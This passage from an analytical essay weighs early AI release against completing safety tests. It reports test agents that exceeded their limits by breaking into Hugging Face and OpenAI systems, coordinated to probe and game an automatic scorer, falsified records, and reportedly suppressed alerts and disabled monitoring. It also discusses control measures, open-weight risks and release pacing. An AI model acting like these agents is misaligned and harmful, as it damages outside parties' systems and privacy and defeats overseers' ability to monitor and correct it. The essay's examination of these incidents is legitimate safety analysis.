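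Stopping the agents took longer than evicting them from Hugging Face. Some spent the following week breaking into OpenAI's own research systems, until the company began ending the tests on 19 July. Repair went fairly well by comparison, because engineers can rebuild a server. But Hugging Face found that the agents had also accessed five customer datasets, and that exposure cannot be undone.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart communicated with each other, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents they considered often unreliable. They did not examine the earlier incidents in training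 or the later break-in at OpenAI, and did not check OpenAI's own account.

The flawed test itself contributed to the harm. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other during the incident. According to METR, the agents that looked for ways to cheat usually had a task that was unintentionally impossible. This problem differs from the one that usually worries people who want developers to finish their tests, which is that a bad test will fail to find a danger.

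A model that can break into other people's computers exposes the public to risk before release, from the time the developer first runs it with tools and a possible route to the internet. Finishing every test before release does not protect outsiders if the tests themselves are dangerous.

That is no reason to release sooner, because a release would give many more people access to the same abilities, and some would want to misuse them. But the customers' version was safer in one respect. When OpenAI later repeated this kind of test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. A tester who leaves out such protections to measure a model's full abilities has to compensate with stronger isolation and closer monitoring.

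Containment is therefore necessary at both stages, and it has to include someone who can intervene. Fazl Barez told the Science Media Centre that people need safeguards that detect when a model crosses its boundaries, and an accurate account of what it has done. OpenAI now requires its reasoning monitors for all training and tests in which its more capable models use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the monitor had raised such an alert, this rule would probably have required staff to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face.

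### The training pauses and California's lawsuit

By late August OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release while it strengthened its research systems. Some work was slowly resuming, but its largest planned run remained on hold. In September it again paused training of its most advanced models. Beaumont reports that it had just disclosed that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by accessing government websites without authorisation. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was confident it had additional safeguards.

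Pausing training stops it from causing new harm, and a company can do so without waiting for customers or a court. This ease of stopping is the clearest advantage of catching a failure before release, when nobody outside the company depends on the model. But two pauses in such a short time suggest that the work was still unsafe after the lessons from July, although some of the incidents may have happened before the first pause.

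On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the intrusion. Bonta accuses the company of misleading the public about safety and of creating a public nuisance by developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The state wants a court to order changes, make OpenAI give up profits from the alleged violations, and impose civil penalties of $2,500 for each violation, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

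California calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", Huo (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. This bears directly on the release-to-learn argument, which holds that developers meet failures they could not have predicted. California's case is stronger for July than for May, based on OpenAI's own dates. The first unauthorised messages may well have been a surprise, but by 8 July OpenAI had seen agents evade their restrictions and cause an outage, and it still ran more tests without its best monitors.

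The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. The numbers don't show how serious the undisclosed incidents were. OpenAI often argues that society learns from the failures of AI systems, but people outside the company cannot learn from failures they don't know about.

OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the lawsuit appears to single out the company over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri also pointed to OpenAI's stronger safeguards and to the technical and independent reports it had published (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The reports count in OpenAI's favour, because a company that wanted to hide the incident would be unlikely to invite METR in. Other labs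 have the same problem, but that is a reason for all of them to contain their tests and does not excuse OpenAI.

### Models that nobody can recall

OpenAI could withdraw the sycophantic update and isolate the model behind the July intrusion because it controlled both. When a developer publishes a model's weights, everyone who downloads them gets a working copy that the developer cannot delete, correct or monitor. Users can also train a copy until it stops refusing dangerous requests, and they don't have to run the filters that protect a hosted service.

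Publishing a model's weights makes misuse harder to notice, trace and stop. The developer will not notice misuse unless somebody reports it, and a victim may have as much trouble identifying the model involved as Hugging Face did. Even if the developer learns of the misuse and the victim identifies the model, they can only try to stop the person responsible, because they cannot take the model back from the thousands of others who have it.

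In July 2025, OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first language models with published weights since GPT-2. Altman postponed the release to allow more safety tests, noting that nobody could withdraw the weights afterwards.

Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe the most important of these tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). To simulate a well-equipped attacker, they trained the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats, with access to web browsing, and on hacking exercises. The model still did worse than o3, which OpenAI had rated below its High threshold in both fields. It might have been slightly more capable in biology than open models from other developers, but it did not advance the frontier by much. OpenAI published the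 weights on 5 August.

This was the kind of fine-tuning test that OpenAI had reportedly skipped for its newest models a few months earlier. OpenAI also postponed the launch to make time for testing, as its critics had wanted it to do with other models. It evidently did not think learning from users was enough for a release it could not reverse.

Even a careful test like this becomes outdated, because the researchers used the training methods and tools of 2025 and people can go on improving a published model for years. They also tested for severe misuse, not for the slow harm that a distressed person might suffer from a companion chatbot built on the model. And the comparison with other open models becomes less reassuring each time a developer repeats it. If every company publishes a model only slightly more dangerous than those already available, no single release looks important, but the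 total danger keeps rising and nobody can undo any of the releases.

Open-weight models cannot be recalled after release, but one helped Hugging Face understand the damage from the July intrusion. When the company first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, their safety filters blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days.

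### From limited harm to catastrophe

None of these harms passed all four steps completely.

| Harm | Noticed | Traced | Stopped | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic update | After three days | Within days | About five days after release began | The model, but not its effects on users |
| Deaths linked to ChatGPT | Software allegedly raised flags for months | Still in dispute | Not in time | Impossible |
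| Intrusion into Hugging Face | Early signs in May; Hugging Face noticed within days | After nine or ten days | Hugging Face shut the agents out; OpenAI ended the tests from 19 July | The computers, but not the loss of privacy |
| Misuse of published weights | Only if somebody reports it | Often difficult | The developer cannot withdraw the model | Depends on the harm |

Visible faults in a hosted model came closest to being noticed and undone in time, followed by damage to computers. With the alleged harm to ChatGPT users, the process failed at an earlier stage, because the warnings did not lead anyone to intervene. Developers who publish a model's weights lose their main way of stopping any harm.

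These cases are only partly comparable to catastrophes. An epidemic or a large attack would not stay hidden in private conversations for months, so people would probably notice it sooner than they noticed the harm the families describe. But they might notice it only because people were already dying, and those deaths could not be undone. The response times are more informative. OpenAI took about five days to withdraw a model whose fault millions of people could see, and more than a week to connect its own agents with a break-in. Both responses would have been too slow for a harm that became irreversible within a day.

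An AI system could also interfere with the first two steps. METR found that agents in the July tests had falsified small parts of about 7% of the records it evaluated, because they wrongly believed that the scorer would read them. According to Boone's description of California's complaint, OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. The July agents were only trying to fool a scorer, but the same skills would also help an AI hide a takeover.

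Limited harm can still prepare a developer for something worse. After July, OpenAI extended its monitoring, set a time limit for responding to alerts and stopped valuable training, which is how people who expect warning signs hope developers will react. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, agreed that the attack was a major warning but thought it might be the last one. That worry is reasonable, because the agents had discussed in writing what they were doing, and OpenAI would have had far less evidence to find if they had learned not to.

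## Whether early release gives society more time to adapt

Part of OpenAI's case is that releasing AI in small steps lets lawmakers, schools, employers and security teams start adjusting early. They would have no time to adjust if a company worked in secret and then released everything at once. In February 2023 OpenAI wrote that it expected powerful AI to make the world change much faster, and that it would be better to adjust to this incrementally.

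Gradual release very likely prepares people better than one sudden release. But a developer can also release gradually at a slower pace or after finishing its tests, and the advantage of gradual over sudden release is not a reason to reject either option.

### Release, wait, learn, release again

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made a similar objection in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* (2023). He wrote that a company that really wanted society to adjust would release one AI, then wait to release the next until society had adapted and safety researchers had learned all they could from the first. OpenAI had instead launched ChatGPT in November 2022 and helped Microsoft launch the Bing chatbot in February 2023, and it was planning to announce GPT-4 within months. Alexander thought OpenAI was gradual only in that it did not do a lot of research in secret and then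 release it all at once.

His standard is too strict as he worded it. Society has arguably not finished adapting to social media, so a company that waited for full adaptation might never release anything. But OpenAI's plan included no waiting period, and the company's releases have since come closer together. The table leaves out smaller updates and specialised models.

| Release | Date | Months since the release above |
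|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 14 |
| o1 (preview) | September 2024 | 4 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 5 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 4 |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 4 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 | July 2026 | 4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 2 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 2 |

After GPT-4o, the gap between releases averaged a little over three months. People may find four small changes a year easier to absorb than one large one, so short gaps are not bad in themselves. The length of the gap matters less than how fast AI improves compared with how fast society adjusts.

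Let *g* be the progress AI makes in a year, *r* the amount of progress society can adjust to in a year, and *D* the progress that remains before AI becomes dangerous. Developers reach dangerous AI after *D*/*g* years, and by then society has adjusted to *rD*/*g* of that progress. Early release raises *r*, since people adjust faster to something they can use. But it also shows rivals and investors what is possible, which raises *g*. If both double, society is no better prepared than it would have been without the release.

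Alexander's main worry was about *g*. He wrote that even harmless chatbots "burn timeline", meaning they use up the years left to prepare. In 2022, forecasters on Metaculus expected superintelligence around 2043. By the time he wrote, they expected it in 2031, which cut the expected time left from about 20 years to 8. To be equally ready, society would have to adjust two and a half times as fast. That figure overstates the effect of OpenAI's releases, because other companies also advanced AI and Alexander himself suspected that the forecasters had overreacted. Still, a defender of early release has to show that it speeds up adjustment more than it speeds up AI.

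### Keeping a lead and hearing an early alarm

Alexander also tried to work out why a company that cared about safety might hurry. He set out three arguments, which are his own reconstructions because he had not asked OpenAI. They concern a lead over competitors, spare computing power, and an early alarm.

According to the argument about a lead, a careful developer should work at full speed until just before dangerous systems arrive, and only then slow down. Researchers learn more from advanced AI than from primitive AI. Someone studying factory robots in the 1970s would have learned nothing useful about controlling a superintelligence. A developer two years ahead of careless ones can slow down for two years before they catch up, but only once, so it should save that time for when research is most useful.

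Alexander doubted that anyone could keep such a lead. DeepMind had lost its lead to OpenAI, and within months of OpenAI's language models, Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable ones. Competition was still fairly close in July 2026, when one issue of an AI safety newsletter, *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026), covered new models from OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Meta.

Two companies have nevertheless slowed down at a late stage, as the argument requires. OpenAI paused training in September 2026. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that his company would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026). Amodei wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and said that no particular incident had prompted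 the delay. The companies have shown more restraint than Alexander feared, but six weeks is little time to gain from years of racing.

The early-alarm argument is that people will take AI seriously only after it does something frightening. When Bing's chatbot threatened its users, people laughed. If a stronger AI killed a few people with a drone, governments might act and companies might agree to stop racing. Alexander thought it would be much better for such an incident to happen five years before the most dangerous systems arrive than five months before, and moving fast now might lengthen that interval.

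The intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 was a warning of this kind, and it caused no deaths. OpenAI changed its rules within weeks, and California sued within four months. But the warning came from an internal test, not a release, and nobody knows whether the danger it pointed to was five months or five years away.

Alexander also doubted the case for hurrying because the safety researchers he knew already had more than enough to study in existing models. One of them thought the case had been sound five years earlier, when there was almost nothing to experiment on. Alexander added that every argument for speed relied on companies and governments behaving well later. He still welcomed OpenAI's essay, but asked the company to state more firmly what would trigger its promises.

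### Spare computing power

The remaining argument is the most technical, and OpenAI did make a version of it. In the February 2023 essay, Altman wrote that shorter timelines would probably bring a slower takeoff because they leave "less of a compute overhang", as quoted by Lovely in *Sam Altman’s Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI’s Safety Strategy*. A timeline here is the time until AGI arrives, and takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. A compute overhang is computing power that already exists but that developers are not yet using to its full effect. The argument goes like this:

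1. An AI's abilities depend on its algorithms and on the computing power behind them.
2. Chipmakers keep improving and selling chips whether or not AI research advances.
3. If AI research slows, unused computing power therefore builds up.
4. Once someone finds the right algorithm, developers can apply all of that power at once, and AI improves abruptly.
5. If developers use the power as it becomes available, no reserve builds up, and later progress has to wait for new machines.

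If available computing power doubled every year and AI research stopped for five years, developers would have 32 times as much computing power when research resumed. They might then go through five years' worth of doublings in a few months, leaving society less time to adjust.

Alexander's version focuses more on algorithms. If researchers find the easy improvements now, progress will depend on buying bigger computers, which is slow and hard to hide. A company that has just spent $100 million on computers needs a while to raise $1 billion. If researchers leave the easy improvements undiscovered, an AI somewhat smarter than people could find them itself and become vastly smarter before anyone noticed.

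*Are short timelines actually bad?* tentatively agrees with Altman that short timelines and a slow takeoff are the safest combination. Its author would slow AI progress if possible, but is less sure about stopping it for five years. The essay adds that the apparent nearness of AGI has had a social benefit by drawing university students into safety research and giving them practical problems to work on.

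The second step is the weak point. It was plausible when people bought most advanced chips for games and general computing, but AI companies now drive much of the demand. Lovely argues that Altman undercut his own reasoning when he set out to expand the world's production of AI chips. If spare computing power makes a takeoff more dangerous, producing more chips would add to the danger.

Altman could reply that computing power is not spare if companies use it immediately. Companies have been buying it to use. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent about $410 billion on capital investments in 2025, and Tom's Hardware expected them to spend $725 billion in 2026 in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*.

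But companies can reassign chips that are already in use. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and former chief scientist of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that much of the large companies' computing power goes to answering customers' requests. A company that found a much better algorithm could use those chips for training instead, or to run a great many copies of its new AI.

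Sutskever also noted that important ideas have taken little computing power to test. Researchers built AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition system that helped start the boom in deep learning, with two graphics processors. The experiments behind the transformer, the design underlying today's language models, used no more than 64. He expects current methods to stop producing major advances and thinks nobody yet knows how to build what comes next. If he is right, an enormous stock of computers will already exist when someone works it out, which is the situation that moving fast was meant to prevent.

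The reasoning about overhangs may still be sound, but the build-up of computing power has made it a poor reason to hurry. It was also never a direct reason for release, because a developer can use computing power to train models without releasing them. Release brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips.

### Why Sutskever changed his mind

Sutskever's views on gradual release are unusually informative because he founded a company on the opposite plan. In June 2024, soon after leaving OpenAI, he and two partners started Safe Superintelligence (SSI). Its founding statement described SSI as a "straight-shot" laboratory with "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence" (Safe Superintelligence), and it would sell nothing until it had built one. By the time SSI started, OpenAI had in effect become a commercial business, which Altman said was necessary "to pay the bills"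 (Fortune, 2024).

When Patel asked whether SSI still intended to go straight to superintelligence, Sutskever answered "Maybe". He still saw merit in working away from the market, because companies that compete for customers face difficult trade-offs. But he said SSI might change its plan because superintelligence might take a long time to build, and because he saw great value in having the most powerful AI out in the world where people can see its effects.

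He thinks people cannot prepare for something they cannot imagine, so "you've got to be showing the thing." In his view, reading an essay about what AI will do is nothing like watching an AI do it. He compared discussing AGI to a young person discussing what it is like to be old and frail, who can have the conversation but soon returns to a life in which they are neither. He believes even most people who work on AI cannot imagine the systems they are heading towards.

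He expected that once AI became visibly more powerful, fierce competitors would begin to cooperate on safety, governments and the public would want to act, and AI companies would become much more paranoid. Events over the following year partly supported his prediction. On 30 November 2026, Altman called for limits on superintelligence and Amodei for a "speed limit" on AI development, within hours of each other. However, an accident in a test had alarmed OpenAI at least as much as anything it had shown the public.

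Patel also argued for gradual release because aircraft and the Linux operating system had become safer mostly through people using them, noticing failures and fixing them. He could think of no field of engineering in which thought alone had improved safety as much. Sutskever did not really dispute this. He said that even a company aiming straight for superintelligence would release it gradually, so the question was what it should release first. He pictured the first version as a brilliant 15-year-old, eager but ignorant, who would learn each job by trial and error.

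His change of mind is narrower than it may sound. He hedged about whether it would alter SSI's plans and never suggested releasing a model before its tests were complete. He wants release largely for communication, and a company can show people a powerful AI without letting everyone use it. It could publish demonstrations, or let journalists, officials and researchers work with the model. These audiences would see less than millions of users do, and might suspect the company of choosing flattering examples, but the risk would be much smaller.

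If SSI starts releasing products, it may also have commercial reasons. Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (August 2026) reported that the company had raised $7 billion and that investors were thought to be pressing Sutskever to move towards a launch. One investor said that SSI would release its first language model within days, but Sutskever himself said nothing.

### What the public does not see

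People can adjust only to the AI they know about, and companies have stronger models than the ones they sell. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the general public for about two months in 2026. OpenAI's staff used its long-running model before anyone outside the company could, and the public never got access to GPT-6.1 Astra.

Delaying a model's release by a few months matters more when progress is faster. If AI improves twice as quickly, a model kept private for three months ends up twice as far ahead of the public ones. The Decoder reports that OpenAI expects AI's own work on AI research to determine the pace of progress. In that case, a company could develop several generations of models internally, each helping to build the next, while the public saw only some of them. Landymore reports that Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones,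 although Amodei had earlier called for 60 days.

Secrecy about unreleased models makes it harder for society to adapt. A company can reduce that secrecy by reporting what the models can do, without exposing the public to the risks of using them.

Released models have taught people less than the argument suggests. Three years after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) remarked on how much "daily life just kept going" after computers learned to converse, and said that most of the world still saw AI as "chatbots and better search". People may have absorbed the change calmly, which would be a success for gradual release. But if they misunderstood what AI could do, they were not preparing for what came next. In November 2026, AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. According to Landymore, this threw the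 field into disarray, although mathematicians had been able to use steadily improving chatbots for four years.

### Attackers and defenders in 2026

Computer security offers a more measurable test, because people had years of warning that AI would help hackers and could take well-known precautions. Landymore describes a recent spate of attacks in which people used or may have used AI. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre saw "a marked rise" from September 2026. Attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. In Japan, the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches through unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026). That was about eight times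 the daily rate in spring, when it received fewer than 200 a month. Investigators think many of the breaches involved AI, but nobody knows how many.

The British agency said that the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen. So the victims mostly knew, or could have known, how to protect themselves, but four years of publicly available AI had not led them to do it.

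Attackers adapt more easily than defenders. A criminal can try a new tool the day it comes out, whereas a hospital has to find its old machines, pay for new ones and train its staff, all without interrupting patients' care. Releasing a model to both at once gives them the same amount of time, but the criminal can do more in it. Defenders who are already well organised can respond faster. Hugging Face, for example, used AI to detect OpenAI's agents and to analyse the damage in hours.

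The figures count against the assumption that people adapt simply because a technology is available, but they don't prove that gradual release failed. If companies had kept every capable model secret until 2026 and then released the best of them, the wave of attacks might have been far worse. One cautious company could not have prevented the attacks that did occur, since the attackers relied heavily on open models. Giving defenders a head start, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, makes better use of the time than giving everyone access at once.

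### How much time the tests would cost

Institutions adapt over years, while the tests in dispute take from days to a few months. OpenAI ran its main tests of GPT-4o in one week. If it had spent five weeks, people would have had one month less with that model. Adding a month to every release since 2022 would not have widened the gaps between models, and it would have made little difference to a legislature that needs three years to write a law.

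Testing and adaptation can also happen at the same time. OpenAI was already testing GPT-4 when it launched ChatGPT with a weaker model in November 2022. For more than three months, people got used to the weaker model while OpenAI worked on GPT-4's safety. A developer that releases in steps has an earlier model in public use while it tests the next one, so society keeps learning during the testing.

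Hiscott and colleagues report that in 2026, at the US government's request, OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to trusted partners to allow time to assess the model's capabilities. The public got it on 9 July. The government had earlier asked Anthropic to restrict Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because of their hacking abilities. These delays are a form of adaptation, because officials had learned from earlier models what to check and used that knowledge before release.

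Skipping tests can even slow adaptation. A school deciding whether to allow a chatbot, or a hospital deciding what to protect first, needs to know what the model can do and where it fails. If the developer hasn't found out, each institution has to find out for itself, and some will do so through an accident. During the three weeks before OpenAI published its warning about deep research and biological threats, people could get used to the tool, but they lacked the most important fact for deciding how to respond to it.

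OpenAI itself has argued that delay can help society adapt. In a February 2023 essay, it wrote that developers might need to coordinate a slowdown at critical moments "to give society enough time to adapt", even if they didn't need one to solve the technical problems.
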